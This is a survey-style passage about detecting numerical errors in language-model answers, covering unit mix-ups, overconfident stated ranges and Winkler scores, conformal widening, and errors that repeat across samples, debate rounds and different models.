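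Restating the quantities produced 122 flags, which are sets of three answers that weren't all the same, and rewording produced 15. A flag counted as useful if the method's final answer, usually the majority of the three, was wrong, and as a false alarm if the other two answers outvoted a wrong plain answer. Only one of the 122 flags from restating was useful, and none of the 15 from rewording were.

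Every set of three matching answers was right, so restating gave only one wrong final answer in 1,200 sets. Even a perfect check could have raised only one useful flag. Restating still raised false alarms on about 10% of the sets. By the formula for precision given earlier, about 9% of answers would have to be wrong for half the flags to mark real errors, even if the check caught every error. Atta-Duncan concludes that the experiment doesn't support restating as a way to find errors, but contained too few errors to show which method is better.

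Errors may recur across versions more often for factual questions than they did for word problems. Restating a word problem changes the digits in the calculation, so a slip in one version need not recur in another. But a model that has wrongly learned that the atmosphere's mass is 5 × 10^19 kg can correctly convert that to 5 × 10^16 tonnes, and the two answers will agree. Their agreement is evidence that the model converted the units correctly, but gives little reason to trust the fact.

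### Comparing quantities with different units

Checking bounds may require a model to compare quantities in different units, such as a shelf 110 cm wide and a gap of 1.2 m. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models which of two lengths or masses was larger. The models were usually right when the quantities were far apart, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the two were nearly equal.

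To find out why, Sasaki and colleagues tested which features of a question best predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer. For a 4-billion-parameter model comparing metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true ratio of the lengths explained only 2% of the variation. Two cues, which quantity had the larger number and which had the larger unit, together explained 76%. With 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first cue favors 110 cm and the second favors 1.2 m. The researchers also altered the parts of the model's internal activity that tracked the differences in number and unit. This shifted its answers in the predicted direction more often than altering the parts that tracked each quantity's full size.

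This matters less for large unit errors, since an answer 100 times too big is far from equal to the quantity it is compared with. When a quantity is close to a limit, having a program convert both to the same unit before comparing them is safer. The models in these experiments had to answer immediately, so the results may not apply to a model that writes out the conversion first.

### Unit changes in the middle of a solution

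In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested whether models notice when the units change partway through a calculation. They gave 13 models partial solutions to school word problems to finish. In one version, the last step provided switched to another unit, usually without changing the quantity. For example, one problem asks how many hours someone jogs in eight 30-minute sessions. The altered solution correctly gives the total as 14,400 seconds, which the model must still convert to four hours.

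On 100 problems, average accuracy fell from 94.8% with the original beginning to 86.2% with the altered one. Ministral 3B, the smallest model, fell from 83% to 50%, and GPT-4o mini fell from 97% to 77%. Among the stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 100% to 98%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 91%. With so few problems, only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o mini were statistically significant.

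In one case, the problem asked how many minutes it would take to wash 64 windows, and the altered solution gave the answer as 9,600 seconds. GPT-4o mini worked out the correct answer, 160 minutes, but then converted it back to seconds and answered 9,600. A second call that starts from the first call's working can therefore go wrong even when every line it receives is true.

Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the questions don't specify a unit for the answer. A question such as "How long will it take?" can be answered correctly in seconds or in minutes, but the scoring accepted only one number. Some of the measured drop may come from correct answers in an unexpected unit. Mismatched units can also cause false alarms when a user compares two routes, so both prompts should state the answer's unit.

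## Studies of whether models' stated numerical ranges contain the truth

The checks so far compare two answers using a tolerance that the user picks. A model can also state a range for each answer, which lets the tolerance vary with the question. Suppose it recalls that a district has 100,000 people, with a 95% range of 90,000 to 110,000, then derives 120,000, with a range of 108,000 to 132,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so the standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ are about 5,100 and 6,100. The size of the conflict is

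gap = |difference between the answers| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

which is 2.5 here. If the two errors are independent, chance alone produces a gap that large only about 1% of the time, so the user would flag the answer.

But if both ranges should have been three times as wide, the gap is only 0.84, and chance produces a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. Ranges that are too narrow can also make answers that agree look more certain than they are. If the derivation had given 104,000, with a range as narrow as the first, the user might settle on 102,000, give or take 7,000, when each answer could easily be off by 30,000.

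*LEAP* (2026) uses a similar test in a forecasting method that combines estimates from a language model. The method starts from an estimate based on data and drops any later estimate more than four standard deviations away, treating it as a probable unit mismatch or outdated memory. It uses a fixed table to assign each estimate's uncertainty according to the kind of evidence, rather than asking the model how uncertain the estimate is.

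### Coverage and the Winkler score

Coverage is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. A model's ranges are well calibrated if their coverage matches the stated confidence, so about 900 of 1,000 ranges stated with 90% confidence should contain the true value. Lower coverage means the model is overconfident, and higher coverage means it is underconfident.

Good coverage doesn't make ranges useful. A model could reach exactly 90% by giving an enormous range on nine questions out of ten and an absurd one on the tenth. The Winkler score therefore counts width as well as misses. For a range from L to U,

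score = (U − L) + (2/α) × distance from the range to the true value

where α is 1 minus the stated certainty, and the distance is zero if the range contains the truth. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the true answer is 10^6 and the score measures widths and misses in powers of ten. A 90% range of 10^3 to 10^5 has a width of 2 and misses by 1. With α at 0.1, each power of ten outside the range adds a penalty of 20 points, so the score is 22. A 90% range of 10^3 to 10^7 contains the answer, so its score is just its width, 4. If the first range were given at 99% certainty, the same miss would add a penalty of 200 points, and the score would be 202.

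These penalties are lowest on average for an honest range. Moving the upper end of a 90% range outward by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty for missing by 20 times as much whenever the truth lies above the range. The move is worthwhile as long as the chance of the truth lying above the range is more than one in 20, so the best range leaves 5% on each side.

### Flat coverage on Fermi questions

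*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of 500 training and 500 test questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Each answer is a whole power of ten, such as 10^6 for the number of feet of label needed to wrap enough soup cans to fill an Olympic pool.

One study asked three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok, for ranges whose endpoints were whole powers of ten. On average, ranges stated at 99% confidence contained the listed answer about 65% of the time. Asking for higher confidence hardly increased coverage. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

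If errors follow a bell curve, a 99% range must be about 1.6 times as wide as a 90% range. GPT-4o-mini's ranges seem to have barely widened at higher confidence levels, because its average Winkler score doubled between 90% and 95%, from 27.9 to 55.6, as did the penalty for a miss. The format may have contributed, because a model couldn't move either end of a range by less than a factor of ten.

Errors in the answer key may also have lowered coverage. One example in the paper asks how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania and lists the answer as 10^13. The state's area is about 1.2 × 10^11 square metres and a penny covers about 2.9 × 10^−4 square metres, so the answer should be roughly 4 × 10^14. A model that answered 10^14 to 10^15 would be right but would be scored as a miss at every confidence level.

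Epstein and colleagues' "perception tunnel" hypothesis is that a model has a broad distribution of possible answers but, each time it answers, uses only a slice containing a fixed share β of the probability. It then reports a range for that slice as if it were the whole distribution. If the full distribution is well calibrated, coverage is β times the requested certainty. With β at 0.65, the predicted coverage is 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% at the three levels, close to GPT-4o-mini's results. But β was chosen here to fit the plateau, and a model that repeats its usual range whatever the requested certainty would produce much the same pattern.

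Under this hypothesis, the slice falls in a different place each time, so a user could correct for it by asking for a 90% range many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this recovers the correct ends of the model's full distribution. They report no experiments with the method, and it can't help if the full distribution is centred on a wrong value.

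GPT-4o-mini's coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% when its stated ranges were replaced with ranges built from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The model was asked to answer with a single power of ten, and the most likely answers were collected until their probabilities added up to the requested certainty. However, the Winkler score at 90% worsened from 27.9 to 33.3. Such probabilities can also be badly off. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4o assigned a probability of 99.7% to drawing a red marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones.

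### Newer and stronger models

Three papers tested more capable models. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models for population statistics such as salaries and disease prevalence. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models a tool for searching older articles and had them forecast 1,000 quantities in the news. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models datasets to analyse with code, and many tasks involved estimating the size of one variable's effect on another.

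| Study | Stated certainty | Coverage, all models | Coverage, selected models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9–44% | Claude Opus 4.5 42.6%, GPT-5.2 20.0% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5–79.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.1%, GPT-5.4 75.3% |
| Leban and colleagues | 95% | 39% (pooled) | GPT-6 Astra 46% |

The tasks differ too much to compare the rows with one another, but every model in all three studies was overconfident.

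The first row probably overstates the problem. One question asks what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" without giving a cutoff. It also asks for a "95% confidence interval", which could reasonably mean the margin of error of a large survey. That margin is much narrower than the model's own uncertainty.

The forecasting questions are clearer, and newer models generally did better on them than their predecessors. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. As in FermiEval, models fell further short of the requested coverage when the prompt asked for more certainty, although they widened their ranges somewhat. Naming a percentage helped: GPT-5.4's coverage was 75.3% when the prompt asked for a 90% range and 68.2% when it gave no percentage.

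More reasoning had mixed effects. In the forecasting study, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low reasoning effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%. Hobor and colleagues found that models gave wider ranges at higher effort, but coverage didn't change significantly. In their small trial of web search, the median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, and that result could easily be due to chance.

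*CausalDS* includes the newest models. It also has the most reliable answer key, because the researchers generated the data from known equations. Of the ranges that missed, 72% had a centre within 25% of the true effect but were too narrow. The typical one needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true effect.

These ranges came from standard statistical formulas or from bootstrapping, which recalculates an estimate on many random resamples of the data. Both methods show how much an estimate would vary between samples, but they can miss an error that affects every sample in the same way. In many of the datasets, some variables were available only as noisy measurements, which can cause such an error. The ranges contained the true value 79% of the time when all the measurements were clean and 29% when they were noisiest. Ranges calculated by a program therefore also need checking, especially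 if the program treats imperfect data as exact.

There appear to be no published coverage figures for ranges that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or newer models state from memory. There also appear to be none for forecasting contests between people and AI systems, although some contests include numerical questions.

### When models are underconfident

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) reversed the usual procedure by fixing the width of the range and asking for the probability. The researchers told 11 models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the person's age at death, then to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real chance for any guess, so the researchers didn't need to observe deaths or count hits and misses.

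With a margin of 20 years, the models were on average 80.5% confident and were right 92.0% of the time. With a margin of one year, they were 34.2% confident and were right 9.6% of the time. From the narrowest margin to the widest, their accuracy rose by 82 percentage points, but their confidence rose by 46. They were overconfident when the task was hard and underconfident when it was easy, a pattern that psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect.

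If a model's confidence follows its accuracy only loosely and it is almost certain to be right, most errors in its stated confidence must be too low, because confidence can't go above 100%. A model should therefore be underconfident when someone else sets a generous range. In the other studies, the model had to choose a range wide enough for at least 90% certainty, and it usually chose one that was too narrow.

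The five reasoning models did much better than the six others. Their confidence averaged 53.5%, against a true figure of 54.2%, and the correlation between the two across questions averaged 0.94. The other models averaged 66.5% confidence against a true figure of 52.8%, with an average correlation of 0.48. Lifespans may be an unusually favorable case, because their variation is well documented and the life tables may have been in some models' training data. A model can estimate how much lifespans vary without being able to estimate its own likely error on the population of a district.

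### Widening ranges with past errors

Split conformal prediction corrects a model's ranges using its errors on questions with known answers. The user has the model state a range from L to U for each of n such questions, then calculates

s = the larger of L − y and y − U

where y is the true answer. If the truth is outside the range, s is the distance by which the range missed. If the truth is inside, s is zero or negative. The user sorts these values from smallest to largest and finds the one in position

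k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

Call it q. Every new range then becomes L − q to U + q.

With 19 questions and a target of 90%, k is 18. If the 18th value is two powers of ten, a new range of 10^4 to 10^6 widens to 10^2 to 10^8. This works because the s of a new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions among the other 19. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th value is therefore at least 18 in 20, however overconfident the model was. A 95% target needs at least 19 questions, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

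Epstein and colleagues found that this brought coverage on FermiEval close to the target for all three models. Averaged over the models, it also lowered the Winkler score by 25% at 90% certainty and by 59% at 99%.

The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, ranges that contain the truth for every easy question and 80% of the hard ones meet a 90% target. The guarantee fails if the new questions are harder than the old ones or cover another subject, and a user who changes models has to repeat the procedure.

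In this version, every range gets the same extra width, even on questions the model can answer accurately. Hobor and colleagues instead multiplied each range's width by a common factor, so wider ranges grew by more. Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. But each combination had at most about 30 questions for setting the factor. With so few questions, the largest error determines the factor, so a single very bad answer could widen every range for that combination.

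Like a looser tolerance, wider ranges let more real errors through. In the example above, the user would no longer flag a second answer of 10^8, even though it is 100 times the top of the original range. For cross-checking, it would be more direct to rank the differences between two routes in the same way. A user could collect questions on which the first route is right, sort the differences, and use the one in position k as the tolerance. With α at 0.05, no more than about 5% of correct answers to similar questions would then raise a false alarm. This method doesn't measure how many wrong answers the comparison would catch.

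### Differences between repeated answers

In one small test, differences between repeated answers predicted numerical errors far better than stated confidence did. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* asked four models, with web search on, for the total playing time in one season of each of eight sports leagues. Each model answered every question ten times, in two batches of five. Stability, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, explained 94% of the variation in the batches' average accuracy, while the models' stated confidence explained 2%.

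Part of the relationship between stability and accuracy is automatic. If four answers are right and the fifth is 30% too low, average accuracy drops to 94% and stability to about 86%, because the same outlier lowers both. But if all five answers are 30% too low, stability is 100% despite the error. Some models made a similarly consistent error on the two least-known leagues, repeatedly guessing too many games. The engineer was able to remove such cases by first asking each model for a championship score with search off, then excluding the topics on which it declined to answer. This raised the share of variation in accuracy that stability explained to 99.5%, but with only eight leagues it is hard to know whether the filter would work elsewhere.

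Larger studies differ on how well a model's stated uncertainty tracks its accuracy. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had six models state full probability distributions for 178 statistics from health, employment and finance data, and found a weak link between confidence and accuracy. Qin and Andriushchenko found that all their models gave relatively wider ranges when their estimates were worse, so even ranges that are too narrow may help identify doubtful answers. But they divided both the widths and the errors by the true value, which alone can create some of that relationship. None of these studies compares stated ranges with repeated answers on a large set of numerical questions.

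Repeated answers can also make a model look too certain. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports intervals, predicted from a model's internal activity, that have almost perfect coverage. However, they cover the model's own repeated answers, not the truth, and the two can be far apart. For the small open models described earlier, about 91% of the variance in their Fermi estimates came from errors shared by every answer to a question, which makes the typical error more than three times as large as the spread of the answers suggests.

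## Studies of errors that repeat on every attempt

If a model gives the same wrong number on every attempt, sampling it again makes the number look more reliable, and averaging doesn't correct it. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Carolina Fortuna and Blaž Bertalanič collected 2.51 million estimates from 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 529 Fermi questions. Item-level error, which repeats across a model's answers to the same question, made up about 91% of the variance, so 30 answers from one model gave about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

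They then combined up to 30 answers at a time by averaging their logarithms. Compared with using a single answer, averaging 30 reduced the error by only 1.7% for the median model and by at most 5.4% for any model. If each answer had been equally likely to be too high or too low, averaging would have removed 74–79% of the error.

A single answer missed by about 2.3 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 190, counting every miss larger than five orders as five. Using 30 answers reduced the error by 1.7%, which lowers that factor only to about 175.

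Once the researchers had subtracted the average error for each question and run, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. Each answer was in this sense an independent draw, but from a distribution centred on the wrong value. In tests on four of the models, raising the temperature (the setting that controls how random the word choice is) widened the distribution but hardly moved its centre. The typical spread became more than four times as wide, while the error of a ten-answer average changed by about 1% at most.

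*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports results for ten of the smaller models on the same questions. A single answer came within a factor of ten of the truth 31.6% of the time, and the average of 30 answers did so on 33.4% of the questions. At least one of the 30 did so on 57.3%, partly because 30 scattered guesses have more chances to land near the truth, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of them to pick.

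### Answers that came before the reasoning

Most of these models had little chance to work out an answer before giving it. Both main prompts asked for the final number before the reasoning, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes. One prompt told the model to break the problem into factors, but the model still had to write its answer before any factors. The numbers were therefore closer to recalled answers than to derived ones.

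The model gpt-oss-20b reasons before answering, regardless of the prompt. It was the most accurate of the 15 models and gained the most from averaging. On a separate set of 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, averaging 30 of its answers cut the error by 21.7%, compared with 2.1% for the median model. Its answers to those questions varied much more between attempts, so there was more random error for averaging to remove. Fifteen questions are too few to tell how general this result is.

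Models do much better at school mathematics when they reason before answering. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, groups of five models that answered before reasoning got 34% of GSM8K problems right. After two rounds in which each model could read its own and the others' earlier responses, they got 62% right. The gain was almost the same whether a model could read one other response or 29, so most of it probably came from the chance to reason before answering again.

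The same two rounds changed accuracy on the Fermi questions by less than one percentage point. Reading its earlier reasoning can help a model detect an arithmetic mistake, but it can't supply a missing fact such as the number of piano tuners in a city. This suggests that the prompt isn't the main reason for the shared error, at least in small models. None of the experiments included a frontier model or allowed long reasoning, so current reasoning models may share either less error or more between attempts.

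### The pull towards a million

All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. When the researchers plotted each model's error against the logarithm of the true value, the line sloped downward for every model. The median model's line crossed zero at about two million (10^6.3).

The slopes ranged from −0.21 to −0.48. For Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, the slope was −0.37 and the line crossed zero at about 10^5.6. On that line, the expected error for a quantity of 1,000 is

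−0.37 × (3 − 5.6) ≈ +0.96

so the model's estimate would be about nine times too high. For a quantity of one billion, the expected error is −1.26, and the estimate would be about 18 times too low. People's judgements of size also drift towards the middle of a range, as psychologists have known since at least 1910.

A user can't correct for this by moving every estimate away from a million, because an estimate of 10^9 may come from a quantity of 10^11 that the model pulled down or from a quantity of 10^7 that it badly overestimated. The researchers used nine tenths of the questions to fit a line that predicts the true value from the estimate, then tested it on the rest. The line had a slope below one, so the best correction moved estimates closer together. This correction removed the models' overall tendency to guess too high but left the item-level error almost unchanged. Averaging 30 answers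 cut the error by 1.5%, or by 4.3% when the correction was then applied.

The pull explained only 17% of the item-level variance in the median model. Most of the shared error was specific to the question, so knowing the rough size of the answer would not reveal it.

### Debate and calculators

In another experiment, five copies of a model answered separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own twice. After this debate, the typical spread within a group had fallen by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude. For 12 of the 15 models, at least half of the questions ended with three or more of the five copies giving exactly the same number.

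The item-level error had a standard deviation of 2.64 orders of magnitude both before and after the debate. The total error fell by 2.1% compared with a single answer, and more than half of that reduction came from averaging the five first answers. The procedure generated 15 answers per question. It made eight models more accurate and four less accurate.

To find out what the exchange contributed, the researchers also had models revise their answers without seeing anyone else's. Accuracy improved by about as much as it did with debate, but the spread of answers grew instead of shrinking. Reading other answers therefore made the models agree, but the small gain in accuracy came from answering a second time. A user who sees five copies settle on one number after a discussion has learned very little about whether it is right. Some copies read garbled versions of the others' numbers because the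 software misread certain powers of ten, but leaving out the affected groups didn't change the result.

Estimates got worse when a program did the arithmetic. In this test, a mixed group of five models listed the factors in each estimate, such as a population, a rate and a fraction, and the program multiplied them. The average error of the combined estimate rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of individual answers off by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%.

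The program multiplied correctly, but the models had chosen the wrong factors or the wrong values for them. If four factors are each three times too high, their product is 81 times too high. A model that guesses the total directly makes one error instead of four, and what it has learned about plausible totals may limit that error. Giving the models a list of standard values, such as the world's population and the density of water, added another 0.28 orders of magnitude to the error.

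This was the study's closest equivalent to comparing a recalled answer with a derived one, because the calculator prompt asked for the factors before the total. The derived answers were so scattered that comparing them with direct estimates would probably produce many false alarms. Average errors don't show how often the derived answer repeated the direct estimate's error, so they can't establish how strongly agreement between the two would suggest that an answer is right.

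### People who estimate twice

Psychologists have found a similar limit in people. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler showed that averaging two guesses from one person helps less than averaging guesses from two people. A year later, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig got a larger gain by asking people to reconsider from a different premise before guessing again, which is close to a change of route.

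The closest test with models gave members of a mixed group different methods, such as comparing the quantity with a familiar one, setting upper and lower bounds, or working backwards from the units. The group's error fell by 4.6%, but the improvement was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of methods and prompts in the experiment. All the prompts again asked for the answer first, so the models may not have used the methods to reach their numbers.

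Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reported in 1994 that estimating parts and multiplying them helped people with extreme and very uncertain quantities, but often made their other estimates worse. Fermi questions are mostly about extreme and very uncertain quantities, yet the calculator prompt made the models less accurate. Breaking a quantity into parts helps only if the estimator knows the parts better than the whole, and these small models often didn't.

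### Factual answers that never change

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the same problem in factual questions. They took the answer that a model gives with randomness turned off. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more answers with moderate randomness. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing and inconsistent otherwise.

This is a strict definition. If a model has a 95% chance of giving a particular wrong answer on each attempt, it has only a 46% chance of giving that answer 15 times in a row. Many errors that Tan and colleagues count as inconsistent would look stable to a user who draws three or four samples.

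The study tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. Suppose a small model makes 40 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors in 100 questions, and a large one makes 10 of each. Resampling could expose at most 80% of the small model's errors and 50% of the large one's, although the large model is much more accurate. The models tested date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for newer ones.

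Tan and colleagues then tested error detectors on four models. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies, had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, which leaves little or no variation to measure. Some right answers do vary, so the detector can rank them as more suspect than wrong ones and score below 0.5, the level of guessing.

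Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.53–0.75 on self-consistent errors and 0.67–0.85 on other errors. This fits the result for GPT-5.1 on CRAG, where asking "are you sure?" caught errors that remained when the question was asked through a different route.

### Whether a second model repeats the error

A user can also send the question to a different model. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. That suggests a second model would expose most of the errors that resampling misses.

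Two other studies seem to contradict this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 four-option questions. It reports that the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

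| Study | Answer format | Cases included | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Free text | All self-consistent errors by one model | 9.6% | Close to 0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Mostly ten options | Both models wrong | 42% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues | Four options | Both models wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Manrique and colleagues | Four options | Models that failed | 87% | 33% |

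Part of the gap comes from the question format. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so two models that choose among them at random will match a third of the time. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, which raises the rate further. Questions that ask for free text or a number have no fixed list of wrong answers.

The studies also differ in which cases they count. Suppose one model makes 100 errors. On those questions, a second model is right on 43, wrong in a different way on 23, and gives the same wrong answer on 34. The models match in 60% of the cases where both are wrong (34 of 57). But a user needs the same-error rate across all 100 errors, which is 34%, because any different answer from the second model, right or wrong, exposes the error.

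These numbers are close to those of Kim and colleagues, who also report that two models gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. If the models are equally accurate, that figure and the 60% imply a same-error rate of about 34%. The same calculation gives about 31% for the questions that mostly have ten options. Both estimates are rough because they combine averages over many pairs of models, but they are much closer than the 60% to Tan and colleagues' 9.6%.

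The 9.6% is also a low estimate because it leaves out cases where Llama gave the same wrong answer on most attempts but not all. In those cases, a user who asks Llama only once would usually see the two models agree on that wrong answer.

Another possible reason for the high 87% is that Manrique and colleagues counted the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If four models fail and three of them choose the same option, that share is 75%, but only three of the six possible pairs of models match. When only one model fails, the share is always 100%. Counting matching pairs, as Kim and colleagues did, could give a considerably lower figure for the same answers.

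### What another model adds

Manrique and colleagues found that a majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, almost ten percentage points above the models' average of 74.6%. They still conclude that majority voting doesn't help, because the best model alone was right on 90.5%. The vote fell short of the best model partly because the weakest models' answers counted as much as the others'.

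They also note that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and take this as a sign of what the models know collectively. However, if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

A second model can be worse than no check if the user treats it as a judge. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key to grade others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers right whenever it had made the same mistakes. It often overrated models from its own company the most. Across all the models, pairs from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

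In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They had 38 models respond to open-ended prompts, then measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately, since text with shared patterns compresses better. They compared this measure with the errors the same models made on ten other sets of questions.

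To allow for the answer format, the researchers estimated how often two models would give the same wrong answer by chance, given their error rates and how often the other models chose each wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is that chance level and 1 is complete agreement, the pairs with the most similar text averaged 0.167 and the least similar averaged 0.086. Choosing models that write differently may therefore help, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. The link between difference in text and shared errors was also weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning.

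On Fermi estimates, two models can give different numbers and still share most of their error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of single answers from different models, and 0.91 between the errors of two answers from the same model. Using the formula for the effective number of answers, two answers from different models count as about 1.26 independent answers, and two from the same model as about 1.05. Thirty answers from different models would count as only about 1.65.

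Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with groups that each used only one of them, but no mixture was significantly better than a group of copies of the most accurate model. Fortuna and Bertalanič had more success averaging one answer from each of five models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters and from different developers. With errors capped at three orders of magnitude, the average was off by 1.45 orders, compared with 1.80 for the best of the five alone. Mixtures seem most useful when the models are about equally good, since a much weaker model adds its own errors to the average.

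The size of the second model also matters. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect wrong answers from a model's internal activity. On self-consistent errors, classifiers that used only the activity of the answering model had an AUROC of 0.75–0.86. Adding the activity of a second model as it read the answer raised this to 0.81–0.93. In one comparison, on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, that model's own activity gave an AUROC of 0.83. Used alone, the activity of either of two 3-billion-parameter models gave 0.81, while that of models with 70 and 72 billion parameters gave 0.87. The 72-billion-parameter model was also a Qwen2.5 model, so much of the benefit came from using a more capable model rather than an unrelated one.

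### Why separate attempts share an error

The simplest explanation is that models learn the same false statements from similar text. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. They know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Shared training text could explain the match, but so could an undisclosed connection. Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training data may cause self-consistent errors, but say that controlled experiments are needed to confirm this. These studies didn't trace the wrong answers back to particular texts, so the explanation is plausible but still conjectural.

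The Colombian law questions give more direct evidence that some shared errors start with the question. There were only five that all 15 models got wrong, and Manrique and colleagues inspected each of them. In two, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and models tend to choose a more concrete option. One question depended on a document that the prompt didn't include, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. These are judgements about likely causes, not experimental results. But a model can't answer correctly from a document it hasn't seen, whatever it learned in training, and asking another model won't supply the document.

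A wrong answer key can also make right answers look like a shared error. Leaving out the 29 Fermi questions that the audit had flagged reduced the typical shared error by only 5.3%. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran a broader test, removing from the full set of 529 questions all 144 on which the models' median estimate differed from the key by more than three orders of magnitude, including one that gives a person 2 × 10^90 ancestors. The average correlation between different models' errors then fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

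That drop overstates the effect of wrong answer keys. A question meets the test whether its key is wrong or the models are all wrong together, so excluding these questions also removes the largest genuine shared errors. The true correlation probably lies between the two figures. Even without these questions, item-level error made up 82% of the models' squared error.

A web search may repeat a model's error if it returns the page the model learned the error from. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, models adopted planted false answers from search results 68% of the time. They didn't measure how often an ordinary search returns the source of a model's existing mistake, so how often searches repeat errors in practice is still conjecture. If a search returned the source for half of a model's errors, and the model adopted the page's answer 68% of the time, the search would repeat about a third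 of them. The real share could be higher, because a model may be more likely to accept a page that agrees with its existing answer.

Some training methods could also make errors repeat more often. When there is no answer key, a developer can sample several answers and reward the model for giving the most common one. Suppose a model gives a wrong number 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of the more common answer. The model would give the wrong number 75% of the time after one round, 86% after two and 92% after three. Its answers would be much more consistent when resampled, but its accuracy would have fallen from 40% to 8%.

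This example shows how such training could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. In a 2024 study summarized by Kim and colleagues, Fan Wu, Emily Black and Varun Chandrasekaran found that a model's code varied less than the code in its training data, and that the loss of variety was worse in models trained on human feedback. Less variety would make a wrong number more likely to repeat, but the study didn't measure numerical errors. If the most common answer is usually right, rewarding it can improve average accuracy while making the remaining errors harder to find.

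## Evidence from inside models on whether the routes are separate

A derivation is a second route only if its result depends on its steps. If a model already has a number when it starts to write, it may write steps that lead to that number. Agreement between its recalled and derived answers would then be little evidence that either is right. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether this happened, because a real calculation and a justification can contain the same lines.

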